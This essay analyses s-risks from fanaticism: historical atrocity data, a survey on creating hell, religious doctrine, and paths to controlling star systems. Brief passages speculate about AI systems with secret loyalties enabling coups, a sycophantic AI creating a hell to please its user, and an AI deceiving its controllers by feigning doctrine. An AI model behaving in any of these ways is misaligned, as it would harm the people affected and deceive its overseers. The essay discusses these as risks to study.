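The essay argues that the most dangerous fanaticism requires fixed belief, hatred, and a willingness to use violence. It gives the example of a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but adjusts them in light of evidence, and so could still change his mind. Someone without the hatred would have no motive for mass harm, and someone who hated a group but refused to use violence would not act on the hatred.

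This account usefully explains how the parts reinforce each other, but it overstates how necessary each one is. A Nazi who was 90% sure of his racial theories could kill many people before the evidence changed his mind. Mass harm doesn't require hatred either, since Leopold II of Belgium's agents in the Congo killed millions mainly for profit. Certainty matters more for punishment that lasts thousands of years, because a ruler with doubts would have all that time to reconsider.

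In *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment* (2022), Katsafanas offers a philosophical explanation of why fanatics feel threatened by people who merely disagree with them. His account starts with sacred values, which a person refuses to question or trade against anything else. Someone who treats human life as sacred, rather than just immensely valuable, won't even consider weighing it against other goods. Many people hold sacred values peacefully, so Katsafanas adds three features that distinguish fanatics. They need the value to maintain their sense of who they are, they think it is in danger unless it is widely accepted, and they identify with a group defined by its commitment to it.

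Together, these four features make disagreement feel like an attack. The fanatic sees an outsider's rejection of the value as a threat to the value, to the group and to himself. Katsafanas argues that when all four features are strong, they dispose a person to violent intolerance. He therefore treats violence as a result of fanatical psychology, while Althaus and his co-authors include the readiness to use it in their definition of fanaticism.

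Katsafanas argues that fanaticism depends more on how people hold their values than on what those values are. He distinguishes fanatical groups from violent, intolerant, extremist and cultish ones, although a group can be all of these at once. The Allies used violence against the Nazis without being fanatics. Many white Southerners in the 1960s regarded the Freedom Riders, who challenged racial segregation on buses, as extremists, but few people today would call them fanatical. Having fanatical members does not by itself make a group fanatical either. If some neo-Nazis formed a knitting club and talked only about knitting, the club would not be fanatical, because nothing about it would encourage their fanaticism.

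This account explains forced conversion, censorship and even extermination better than it explains permanent imprisonment. If the problem is other people's disbelief, converting or killing them solves it. A ruler who keeps unbelievers alive in pain for thousands of years needs another motive. Retributivism can supply one, because a retributivist may think that someone who converts under torture still deserves punishment for past disbelief. The worst case therefore requires both a fanatic's view of who is guilty and a retributivist's wish to see the guilty suffer. Robespierre combined the two in 1794 when he said, "To punish the oppressors of humanity is clemency; to forgive them is cruelty."

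Strong moral convictions are much less dangerous than fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time and was as committed to them as many fanatics are to theirs, but he was open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence. Sadists are usually self-centred, while fanatics will often sacrifice their own comfort or die for their cause. The categories overlap, since Hitler and Stalin seem to have been both, and a sadist may find an ideology convenient because it supplies victims and an excuse. A mere conqueror has no reason to keep hurting people who submit, but a fanatic may think they still deserve to be punished.

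Fanatical movements also contain many people who are not fanatics. Some join out of fear or to advance their careers, and others pretend to believe at first and gradually come to believe. A ruler with obedient machines could do without these followers, so the beliefs of one person or a small group would matter more.

### What the historical data show

To measure how much harm fanaticism has done, Althaus and his co-authors collected data on 116 events since 1800 in which intentional mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. The events killed 266 million people, and the ten worst account for 181 million, or 68%. The researchers judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten. One of the eight is the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war and more than twenty million people died. The two exceptions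 are Leopold's Congo, which the researchers attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

They also classified each event that caused more than 500,000 deaths by motive and type of government. Together, these events caused 253 million deaths, 95% of the total. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of the 253 million (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The remaining 15% or so were in neither group.

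These results depend on which events are included. The data leave out factory farming and the famines in British India and under Mao's Great Leap Forward. If we added both famines to the larger events as non-fanatical deaths, using the essay's estimates, the fanatical share would fall from 69% to about 56%, still a majority. If we instead counted the Great Leap Forward as fanatical, because Mao's delusions about farming did much to cause it, the share would be about 66%.

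The count of fanatical cases also depends on other choices. The death tolls for the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, another Chinese war of the nineteenth century, include disease and starvation, and the authors estimate that only about half the deaths came from direct violence. Adjusting for world population would probably have put the Napoleonic Wars in the top ten and reduced the fanatical cases from eight to seven. The most important choice may be starting in 1800, which excludes the Mongol conquests, most of the European conquest of the Americas, and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades. Each of these killed over 15 million people, and greed and conquest explain many of the deaths at least as well as fanaticism.

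The classification is also a matter of judgement, and the authors say they are not historians and are unsure about many cases. By a "major driver" they mean roughly one of the few most important causes, so the 69% covers all the deaths for which fanatical actors were responsible, including many that might have happened anyway. If Germany had gone to war in 1939 under an ordinary nationalist dictator, for example, millions of people would still have died.

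Nearly 80% of the deaths attributed to fanatics happened under totalitarian regimes, so it is hard to separate the effects of belief from those of unlimited power. Althaus and his co-authors reply that the beliefs usually came first. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. This is good evidence that ruling a totalitarian state isn't what made these men fanatics. It doesn't show how many equally fanatical people never gained power, or gained it and did little harm.

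The data also count deaths, while the worry about star systems is mostly about suffering. Althaus and his co-authors chose deaths because they are easier to count. They acknowledge that North Korea has killed only a few hundred thousand people in recent decades while keeping much of its population in misery. Most of the victims in the data died because someone wanted to get rid of them, and a ruler who wants to exterminate a group has no reason to keep its members alive.

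### Conquest and unequal power

A commenter on the essay argued that ideology gets too much of the blame for atrocities. The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people to build an empire, and they tolerated many religions. European colonizers had better weapons than the peoples they conquered and, according to the commenter, would have taken their land with or without an ideology. The commenter compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. On this view, atrocities happen when one side is much stronger than the other, and the remedy is to spread power more evenly.

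Althaus and his co-authors replied that Genghis Khan seems to have believed heaven had given him a right to rule the world. The commenter thought this was weak evidence given the Mongols' religious tolerance, and that seems right, since a ruler can claim divine favour without caring what his subjects believe. Althaus and his co-authors argued more convincingly that unequal power often prevents war because the weaker side gives in. From about 1990 to 2015, when the United States had no serious rival, there were relatively few wars between states and few mass atrocities. They concluded that the values of whoever holds power matter more than how evenly power is spread.

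But one peaceful period under one dominant country can't establish a general rule. Colonial conquest is a counterexample, since Europeans did terrible things to peoples who had little chance of resisting. Unequal power makes an atrocity easier to commit, and the values of the stronger side affect whether it happens. The two explanations are compatible, and the commenter agreed that some atrocities, such as Stalin's Great Purge, resulted from ideology.

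*Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran 2021) combines the two explanations in an economic model in which actors want territory, and their religious, ethnic or political identity affects how much they care about other people's welfare. Using data from 1800 to 2020, Eswaran found that all three kinds of identity were associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. This supports the claim that ideology matters with evidence from outside the small circle of writers on s-risks. But the model assumes that the perpetrators want territory, so it can't show that ideology matters more than conquest.

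The word "fanatical" also poses a problem. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, killers backed by the United States murdered between 500,000 and a million people in a campaign against communism. An Indonesian sociologist cited this in a comment as evidence that confident liberal states can be dangerous too. The authors' reply attributed the massacres largely to fanatical anti-communism and described the American role as a betrayal of liberal principles. That may be correct, but if every politically motivated atrocity counts as fanatical, the finding that fanatics commit most atrocities becomes partly true by definition. An independent test would have to classify movements as fanatical or not before looking at how many people they killed.

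The dispute matters less for the future of star systems than for history. Even if conquest caused most past deaths, a fanatical retributivist has a motive to keep prisoners in pain that a conqueror lacks. The commenter's concern about power still applies, since prisoners on a computer would be weaker than any conquered people has been.

### How many fanatics there are

Althaus and his co-authors estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, roughly 6% to 12% of the world's population, could plausibly count as ideological fanatics. They mostly relied on surveys about support for ideological violence, assuming that people who endorse such violence usually also have a fanatic's certainty and hatred.

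The total is the sum of four rough estimates, reduced to allow for people who belong to more than one group:

| Group | Estimated number of fanatics |
|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million |
| Radical Muslims | about 400 million |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million |
| Radical communists and other left-wing extremists | 5–50 million |

The estimate for Christians relies partly on a survey of 19 African countries from 2008 and 2009. The authors calculated from its results that about 100 million African Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity can often or sometimes be justified. The estimate also uses a 2023 survey in which about 20% of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society. The estimate for Muslims starts from a 2013 report that implies that about 350 million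 Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and makes an allowance for countries the researchers did not survey, such as Saudi Arabia and Iran.

These answers are a poor guide to how many people have all three parts of fanaticism. The American statement about dominion doesn't mention violence, and someone could agree with it while hoping only to win elections and convert their neighbours. Althaus and his co-authors reject a similar question about whether patriots may have to use violence to save the country, because respondents could have been thinking of a foreign invasion. The same caution should apply to the statement about dominion. The figure for ethno-nationalists is hardly more than a guess, as its eightfold range suggests.

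Survey answers may also be wrong in either direction. Some people say they support violence that they would never commit or even vote for, while others hide such views from interviewers. Most of the surveys are ten to twenty years old. Gallup data from 2008 to 2010 imply a similar total, about 760 million adults who think it is sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. But the Gallup question wasn't about ideology, and someone who answered yes may have been thinking of a resistance movement against an occupying army.

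The number of people who would want prolonged suffering for their enemies could be much smaller than the number of fanatics or, if many non-fanatics have strong retributive feelings, somewhat larger. Support for violence is not enough to identify these people, because someone who thinks that apostates should be executed may not want to keep them alive in pain. Althaus and his co-authors therefore ran a separate survey that asked people directly about eternal punishment.

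## Whether anyone would create a hell

Althaus and his co-authors write that they at first found the idea of fanatics building a place of permanent torment extremely far-fetched, and that their survey results made it seem less so. Nobody can build such a place today, so the evidence is about what people say they want and what they believe.

### The survey on eternal punishment

The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084, about 35%. To stay in the sample, participants had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age or birth year. One question asked what proportion of all people deserve extremely happy lives, and a later one asked what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever. Nobody can deserve both, so the researchers also excluded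 anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%, which left ten points for poor arithmetic.

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell did not exist, or came to an end, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever."
- The respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever."
- The world should have a system of that kind.

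People can agree with such statements in a moment of anger, so the researchers looked for respondents whose answers were consistent. They called a respondent "consistent and concerning" on a statement if they rated it 5 or higher, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of all people deserve such pain forever. The duration question had eleven options, from "not at all" through minutes, hours and millions of years to "forever".

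| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: other four countries | Consistent and concerning: US, UK and Pakistan | Consistent and concerning: China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create the system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have the system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Most of those in Britain and America who agreed that we should create hell also met the other criteria, but fewer than half did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

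The rule counts respondents as "consistent and concerning" only if they would condemn at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. It excludes someone who wanted eternal torture for only a few thousand mass murderers, although that view is consistent and most people would find it concerning. More than half of respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people want severe punishment only for a small number of serious wrongdoers.

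The wish to create hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism, as measured by a version of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality. Its correlations with several statements that express fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The correlation was highest for the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. It was 0.32 for the belief that some people, texts or traditions are always right and that nobody should doubt them.

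These links are modest. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's answers, and one of 0.37 for about 14%. Part of each link may also arise because some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, and they would score high on hell, sadism and fanaticism alike.

### Careless and insincere answers

The Pakistani results depend heavily on the rule for counting someone as wanting a hell. While 51% agreed that we should create hell, only 25% both agreed and chose "forever", and only 10.5% met every criterion. About half of those who agreed with a statement about extreme suffering "forever" chose a shorter time when asked directly, so some of them can't have been reading closely. The further drop from 25% to 10.5% casts less doubt on the answers, because a person can want eternal punishment and think that very few people deserve it.

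Only 13% of the Pakistani participants passed the checks, the lowest rate of any country, and Althaus and his co-authors call this their least reliable sample. If Pakistan supplied a sixth of the original participants, about 67 people remained, and 10.5% of them would be seven people. With a sample that small, the true figure could be between about 5% and 20% from sampling error alone.

Random clicking can't explain all of the results. Someone who answered at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven (43%), choose "forever" one time in eleven, and nearly always put the last slider at 1% or more. That person would meet every criterion about 4% of the time, well below the rate in any of the six countries. But random clicking could explain much of the agreement with the statement alone outside Britain and America, where the lowest rate was 51%. Someone who always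 chose the most extreme option would meet every criterion, but would also say that everyone deserves a happy life and so fail the check on percentages.

Careless answers can inflate the survey's figures. In the comments on the essay, a reader noticed that a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain, and called this too crazy to be true. The figure came from a table that included people who had failed the checks. Among those who passed, a quarter put the proportion at 10% or more. The reader replied that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, some careless ones had probably passed too.

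Clare Harris, the co-author who analysed the survey, replied that the share of "consistent and concerning" respondents stayed much the same when she included people who had failed the attention checks. This is only partly reassuring. If those people had clicked at random, including them should have lowered the share towards 4%. It apparently didn't, so many of them must have chosen harsh answers without paying much attention, and some of those who passed may have done the same. A stricter sample of 748 people, who also reported fluency in the survey's language and wrote serious answers to open questions, gave similar but somewhat less retributive results.

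Dishonest answers are harder to detect, because someone who lies for fun can also claim to have been honest. Online panels of volunteers have misled pollsters about extreme opinions before. In December 2023, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* suggested that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When other researchers gave the same statement to a randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed. The survey on hell had more safeguards than most polls, but its participants were also paid online volunteers, so its figures could be several times too high.

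Comparisons between countries are weaker still. The researchers recruited the British and American participants through one company, Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another, Positly. A difference between China and America could therefore come from the companies' different pools of paid volunteers. The choice of company matters, since 39% of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly, a share much closer to the national figure. Translators may also have given "evil" or "deserving" a slightly different meaning in each language.

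### What a stated wish predicts

Even an honest and attentive answer may be weak evidence of what a person would do. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that many respondents read fast to earn more per hour and treated the questions as a chance to condemn evil people. Others may value hell because they think fear of it keeps people honest, and might be content if it stayed empty. Countries where more people believe in hell have lower crime rates, even after researchers control for wealth and belief in heaven.

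A person can also have a vivid wish to torture someone and refuse to act on it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy in which he blinds and paralyses Hitler, keeps him alive on a respirator, and gives him a cancer that makes every moment feel like an eternity in hell. Sapolsky insists that he would never want to carry this out, and his scientific work has made him distrust the impulse. Other people with the same fantasy might not distrust it.

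The survey weakly suggests the same gap. In Britain and America, slightly fewer people said they would create a system of eternal pain themselves than said we should create hell. But the difference is only a few percentage points, and people didn't have to give anything up for either answer. A test that required them to do so would be more informative.

Althaus and his co-authors reply that technology may close the gap. The crew of the *Enola Gay* probably could not have killed Hiroshima's inhabitants by hand, but they could drop an atomic bomb on the city. With a sufficiently powerful AI, a ruler might only have to state a preference, which would be as quick and abstract as answering a survey. This is a good point about effort and squeamishness, but someone who knows that a machine will carry out their answer is in a different position from someone ticking boxes for money, and many people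 would presumably think again.

We therefore can't infer from the survey what proportion of people would build a hell. But even if the survey is quite inaccurate, the number could still be large. Suppose that a perfect survey would find 10% of adults "consistent and concerning", and that one in a thousand of these would really build a hell if they could. That would be one adult in 10,000, or more than half a million people worldwide. The one in a thousand is invented for illustration, and the real proportion could be far lower, but it would be surprising if nobody meant what they said.

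### Hell in Christianity and Islam

Christianity has about 2.4 billion followers and Islam about 2 billion, and hell is a central idea in both. In the United States, 62% of adults believe in hell, according to Pew Research Center, fewer than believe in heaven. The evangelical magazine Christianity Today (2021) reported Pew's findings that 53% of Americans think people in hell suffer psychologically and physically, 51% think they become aware of the suffering they caused in life, and 49% think they cannot have a relationship with God.

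Believers also disagree about who goes to hell. About four in ten American adults think people who don't believe in God can go to heaven, according to Pew Research Center's *Views on the afterlife*. Christianity Today reported that 68% of Catholics take a similar view, compared with 34% of Protestants and 21% of evangelicals. This disagreement matters because a fanatic who built a hell for everyone outside the faith would condemn billions of people to it.

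Thomas Aquinas, perhaps the most influential Christian theologian, wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked" and that God lets them see it perfectly. He explicitly denies that they rejoice in the punishment as such, though readers often take him to mean that they enjoy other people's pain. They rejoice in God's justice and their own deliverance. In modern terms, his saints are retributivists, not sadists. This distinction defends their character, but it would not help the damned, and a fanatic who thought eternal punishment just could quote Aquinas in support.

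One scholar counts at least 92 significant passages about hell and 62 about paradise in the Quran. In verse 4:56, God replaces the skin of unbelievers whenever the fire has burnt it through, so that they keep feeling the punishment. Two reports of Muhammad's words in the collection of al-Bukhari, which has great authority among Sunni Muslims, imply that about 99% or even 99.9% of people will go to hell. In the report with the higher figure, though, Muhammad comforts his frightened companions by telling them that nearly all the damned will come from Gog and Magog, the monstrous peoples of the last days, and that he hopes Muslims will make up half of the people in paradise.

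According to the European Academy of Religion and Society's *Fire and brimstone*, the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali thought that Barzakh, the state between death and resurrection, might also hold people who go to neither heaven nor hell. Sufism, one of the oldest Islamic traditions, emphasizes divine mercy over retribution.

Many Christians reject eternal torment. Universalists believe that God will eventually save every soul, and annihilationists believe that unredeemed souls cease to exist. Althaus and his co-authors say that both views are popular among ordinary believers and have wide support among scholars of many denominations. Hindus and Buddhists also have a hell, called Naraka, but suffering there is a natural consequence of what sinners did. They stay only until they have worked off their bad karma, so someone who wanted to imitate Naraka would have to release the prisoners eventually.

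The most important religious objection to building a hell is that judgement belongs to God. In both Christianity and Islam, God alone created hell, so a ruler who sent people to a hell of his own would be claiming a power that no human has. This objection applies even to believers who accept eternal torment. Althaus and his co-authors accept it. They know of no serious theologian who has ever proposed that people build a hell, and they think most theologians would call the idea blasphemous.

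Theologians' silence about humans creating a hell is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of them has had a reason to discuss something impossible. Believers who reserve the last judgement for God have also punished people cruelly in his name. Christian courts burned heretics alive, although they left the fate of the soul to God. A former Iranian official has alleged that prison staff raped virgin prisoners to keep them from going to paradise. If the allegation is true, the perpetrators tried to decide where their victims would spend eternity, though they still left the creation of hell to God.

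### From belief to a built hell

Firm believers have another reason not to build a hell, because they think one already exists. If God will punish the wicked forever, a human prison would only start their punishment earlier. The survey question avoided this problem by asking people to imagine that there was no hell. The more dangerous believer may therefore be one who still thinks the wicked deserve eternal pain but is no longer sure that God will inflict it, though such a person lacks some of the certainty that defines a fanatic.

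Althaus and his co-authors describe several speculative ways people might come to act on their beliefs. They call these conceivable rather than likely.

Some fanatics might want to make scripture come true. People have often acted to fulfil prophecies. Islamic State wasted resources on Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a saying attributed to Muhammad names it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. Some Christian Zionists support Israel's territorial expansion because they expect it to bring on the end times. A ruler with advanced technology might similarly see building the heaven and hell described in scripture as an act of faith.

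The comparison with believers who fight in a prophesied battle is weak because the prophecy gives humans a part in the battle, whereas the scriptures leave the running of hell to God. To justify creating a hell on religious grounds, a ruler would have to believe that God had chosen him to carry out judgement. A ruler could come to believe this, but it would be a new doctrine, and most of his fellow believers would probably reject it.

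An AI might also build a hell to please its user. Existing chatbots often flatter people, partly because companies train them on human ratings and raters tend to reward answers that match their own views. Suppose that a religious fanatic controls a much more powerful system with the same fault. The system rearranges the world to make his beliefs true, instead of just telling him that they are, and makes the result look like God's work. It places him in paradise and, because his holy book has led him to expect a view of the damned, creates a hell that he can see, although he never asked for one.

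This story is even more speculative than the others. An AI that only wanted to satisfy its user could show him convincing images of people in torment without creating any minds that suffer. That would be easier than running a real hell, and he would never know. The AI would need real victims only if it also cared about the literal truth of scripture, and nobody has shown why training for flattery would produce that goal.

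New sects would be freer to ignore the theological objection, since their founders could write their own doctrine. Existing scriptures don't mention mind uploading, so a sect might decide that uploading is the promised resurrection and that whoever runs the computers is the judge. The Taiping movement, whose leader proclaimed himself a messiah, quickly raised an army around an idiosyncratic version of Christianity. A powerful individual might be able to act on a private religion without any followers.

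It is hard to rule this route out or estimate its probability, because the range of possible sects is enormous and one would be enough. Most new sects fail, and very few have made the suffering of outsiders their main aim.

Secular rulers might also build a hell for "traitors", "counterrevolutionaries" or anyone else whom their ideology treats as beyond redemption. Althaus and his co-authors think that religious fanatics are the greater concern, since hell is so prominent in the two largest religions. But secular fanatics could reasonably be considered the greater concern, because they have no God to leave judgement to and may think that an enemy who dies has escaped. Respondents from China, a mostly non-religious country, were among the most likely to be "consistent and concerning", even if careless answers explain part of the result. Secular people also know what hell is supposed to be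 like. The European Academy of Religion and Society notes that religious imagery has shaped ideas of the afterlife well beyond the faiths that produced it.

No major secular ideology has taught that its enemies should suffer forever. Stalin's police tortured people for confessions and usually shot them afterwards, and labour camps used their prisoners for work. Creating a secular hell would require someone to add eternal punishment to such an ideology, just as creating a religious one would require someone to take over God's role. The secular step seems somewhat easier because it contradicts no sacred text, but this is a guess about people who don't yet exist.

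Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) is a useful thought experiment about who would keep a hell running, though fiction is not evidence that anyone would. Several of its civilizations torture the recorded minds of their dead in simulated hells. One species, the Pavuleans, uses the threat of hell to control the living. An industrialist named Veppers has made some of his fortune supplying the hardware, and over a century he has collected about 70% of all the hells and housed them on his country estate. He has no moral interest in the prisoners, and when it looks as if the contracts may become worthless, he secretly arranges an attack to destroy the hells.

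Banks's story suggests that a hell could involve many people who don't want anyone to suffer. Veppers wants money, so he closes the hells when closing them suits him better. The Pavulean rulers want obedience, which requires only that people believe hell is real. A convincing film could frighten the public as effectively as real torture, as long as nobody exposed it as fake. A ruler who wanted obedience might still run a real hell to avoid that risk. But a ruler who thought the prisoners deserved their pain would have a reason to keep it running even if the public never heard of it.

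## How such actors could come to control star systems

Nobody can build a prison around a star without first controlling the star. A cruel or fanatical person, or an AI with similar aims, could get that control in four ways:

- They could take over a power that already dominates Earth or the Solar System and direct all later settlement. For this, one power has to get decisively ahead of the rest, and the wrong person has to control it at the time.
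- They could rule one of several states that divide space among themselves. The state would have to survive until settlement began and get a share of the territory, but it would not have to defeat anyone.
- They could leave early and found their own settlement. They would need a ship, machines that could build an economy at the other end, and rivals who neither stopped nor overtook them.
- They could take over a settlement that other people had founded, through a coup or a gradual change in what the settlers believed. They would need no power on Earth, but the settlement's institutions would have to be weak enough to capture.

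### Taking over a dominant power

Obedient AI systems could help someone seize a country as well as rule it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone involved in training AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed while armies and ministries adopted them. A few people might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

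Power could also become concentrated without a coup. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, automation could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups huge AI workforces. Such a group could take over existing institutions or become so rich that those institutions no longer mattered. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes like these could also lead to extreme concentration. Ruthless people have an advantage in a coup or revolution, but a gradual shift would favour the owners of the AI systems, most of whom presumably don't want to torture anyone.

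*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The estimates come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive.

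These figures don't cover what the 25 people would want. If one such group in twenty were controlled by someone who wanted enemies to suffer indefinitely, the chance of that outcome would be a little over 1%. The one in twenty is invented, and the true proportion could be much lower. It could also be higher than among ordinary politicians, since people with strong dark traits seem somewhat more likely to seek power.

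AI systems might refuse to help such actors, but this would be little protection against someone who controls the systems' training. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much language models help users who seek to shift power, and whether this depends on who is asking, in which language and whom the request affects. It cites Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who found that eight models favoured democratic values and leaders but were more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin.

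Even if no one dominated Earth, someone might come to dominate the Solar System by being the first to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun that together could collect most of its energy. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could take Mercury apart for material and use the power from each batch of panels to build the next. The plan takes about 31 years, with 99% of the mining in the last four. When the leader finished, a rival four years behind on the same plan would have about a hundredth as much material. The leader could use the extra energy for weapons.

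That calculation assumes that the rival doesn't react. Any state with self-copying machines would have the same reasons to expand, and it would be very unlikely to wait four years after noticing what the leader was doing. The leader might disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, but probably not for long. The machines also don't exist yet. The model shows only that a short lead could be decisive if someone gained one.

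### Fanatics' handicaps

Althaus and his co-authors give several reasons why fanatics usually lose, the most obvious being that fanatics start from a weak position. They count only three authoritarian states that are clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of world output, and the leading AI companies are mostly American.

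Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies. Communists despise religious fundamentalists as superstitious, fundamentalists despise communists as godless, and nationalists from different countries fight each other. Democracies can cooperate despite many disagreements. Still, fanatics sometimes work together when it suits them, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years.

Dogma leads to bad decisions. The Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought a reluctant United States into the war. Dogmatic regimes can limit the damage by letting engineers think freely about weapons, as Nazi Germany did with the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Such regimes can also steal technology from other countries.

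Talented people tend to leave such regimes if they can. Many of the Jewish scientists who fled Nazi Germany later helped its enemies. More recently, over 70% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering stayed in the United States. However, the most oppressive regimes close their borders, as North Korea does.

AI could reduce some of these handicaps. A country whose researchers are machines loses little when its human scientists emigrate, and a thief who copies a powerful AI system gets something closer to a whole laboratory than to a blueprint. Dogma might become a greater handicap, since an AI that had to affirm false doctrines could lose to one trained to find the truth. But the AI might instead learn to repeat the doctrine to the people who control it while ignoring it in its work, as some weapons engineers presumably did.

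These handicaps also take time to have an effect. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years despite its inefficient economy. If a fanatical state obtained AI that gave it a decisive advantage in its first twenty years, its later stagnation would come too late to stop it.

### Fanatics' advantages

Most fanatics who have won power, including Lenin, Mao and the Iranian revolutionaries, took it through a coup or a revolution. They had strong reasons to try, because they were certain of their cause and despised compromise. They were also loyal to each other and willing to use terror, and some were ready to die. A cautious, kind politician would rarely attempt a coup and would probably be bad at it.

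But these examples can't show how often fanatics' coups succeed, because people remember Lenin much better than the many revolutionaries whom the police arrested early on. Hitler's own coup attempt failed in 1923, and he later came to power through elections, deals with conservatives and street violence. To know whether fanaticism helps, we would need to compare fanatics' success rate with that of merely ambitious generals, which Althaus and his co-authors don't do.

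Having fewer scruples gives fanatics more options. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, and Iran sent child soldiers into human wave attacks. A threat to start a nuclear war is also more believable from someone who hates his enemies and doesn't mind dying. But unscrupulous acts often bring little benefit. Nazi and Japanese doctors carried out lethal experiments on prisoners, which gave their regimes no large advantage. This could change if a regime could get more work out of digital minds by making them suffer, since a humane competitor would have to do without that extra labour or find a kinder way to get it.

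Fanatical and authoritarian states often prioritise weapons over everything else. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes do, and North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its military and nuclear programme. But its economy produces only about $30 billion a year, so this spending comes to about $7.5 billion, less than 0.03% of American output. North Korea could never conquer the world on that budget, although the spending has helped to protect it from invasion.

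Ambition may matter more in space than on Earth. Most people would be content with a comfortable life on one planet, and many would see no point in owning a distant star. But people with aims as large as Hitler's thousand-year Reich or Islamic State's worldwide caliphate have a reason to claim territory that nobody else wants yet.

These advantages don't make today's fanatical states likely to overtake the democracies. But the handicaps of fanatical states are much less reassuring when fanatics take over a country that is already ahead, because they would inherit its scientists, allies and AI companies, and might need them only for a short time. A democracy's lead in AI also does not guarantee that voters will control the AI. By default, a company's chief executive and board may be the people who can give orders to the most capable systems.

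The list of fanatical states could also change quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Unless people begin to settle other stars very soon, whoever rules when settlement starts will probably hold an ideology that doesn't exist today or has changed a great deal by then.

### Holding one state among several

A ruler could gain a share of space without defeating its rivals. North Korea has survived despite the handicaps that kept it from becoming a great power, and a fanatical state could do the same in an age of powerful AI. It would have to avoid invasion and revolution until space settlement began, and then either launch its own ships or get territory by agreement.

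Such a state might gain many stars through a treaty. If governments divided the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars in proportion to present economic output, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan would together get at least 500 million. Dividing the stars by population would give the three countries about two billion. Nobody knows whether there will ever be such a treaty, but a small state could ask for a tiny share of the stars and still receive an enormous territory.

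Other governments could refuse to give any star systems to a regime they expected to torture people, but they might also agree to it to keep the peace, especially if the regime had nuclear weapons and the stars seemed worthless at the time. Great powers have often tolerated or even helped cruel governments for strategic reasons. The Western Allies fought beside Stalin, and during the Cold War the United States backed authoritarian coups in Iran, Guatemala and Chile.

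A regime can also stop being fanatical before it gets to space. China is still authoritarian, but pragmatic officials abandoned Mao's revolutionary politics within a few years of his death. A fanatical state could bring its ideology to another star only if each generation of leaders kept believing in it, or if one leader lived long enough that no successor was needed.

If fanatics expand from Earth with a state's resources, they therefore seem more likely to do it this way than by taking over a dominant power, because they would only need to survive, which is easier than winning. A sadist without an ideology could also do it this way, by becoming the dictator of an ordinary country that already had a claim to some stars.

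### Leaving early

Founding a settlement would require fewer people than ruling a state, and might require far less money than it seems. If machines could copy themselves, a ship would only have to carry enough equipment to make more. Once the technology was common, a rich individual or a small sect might be able to afford to send one.

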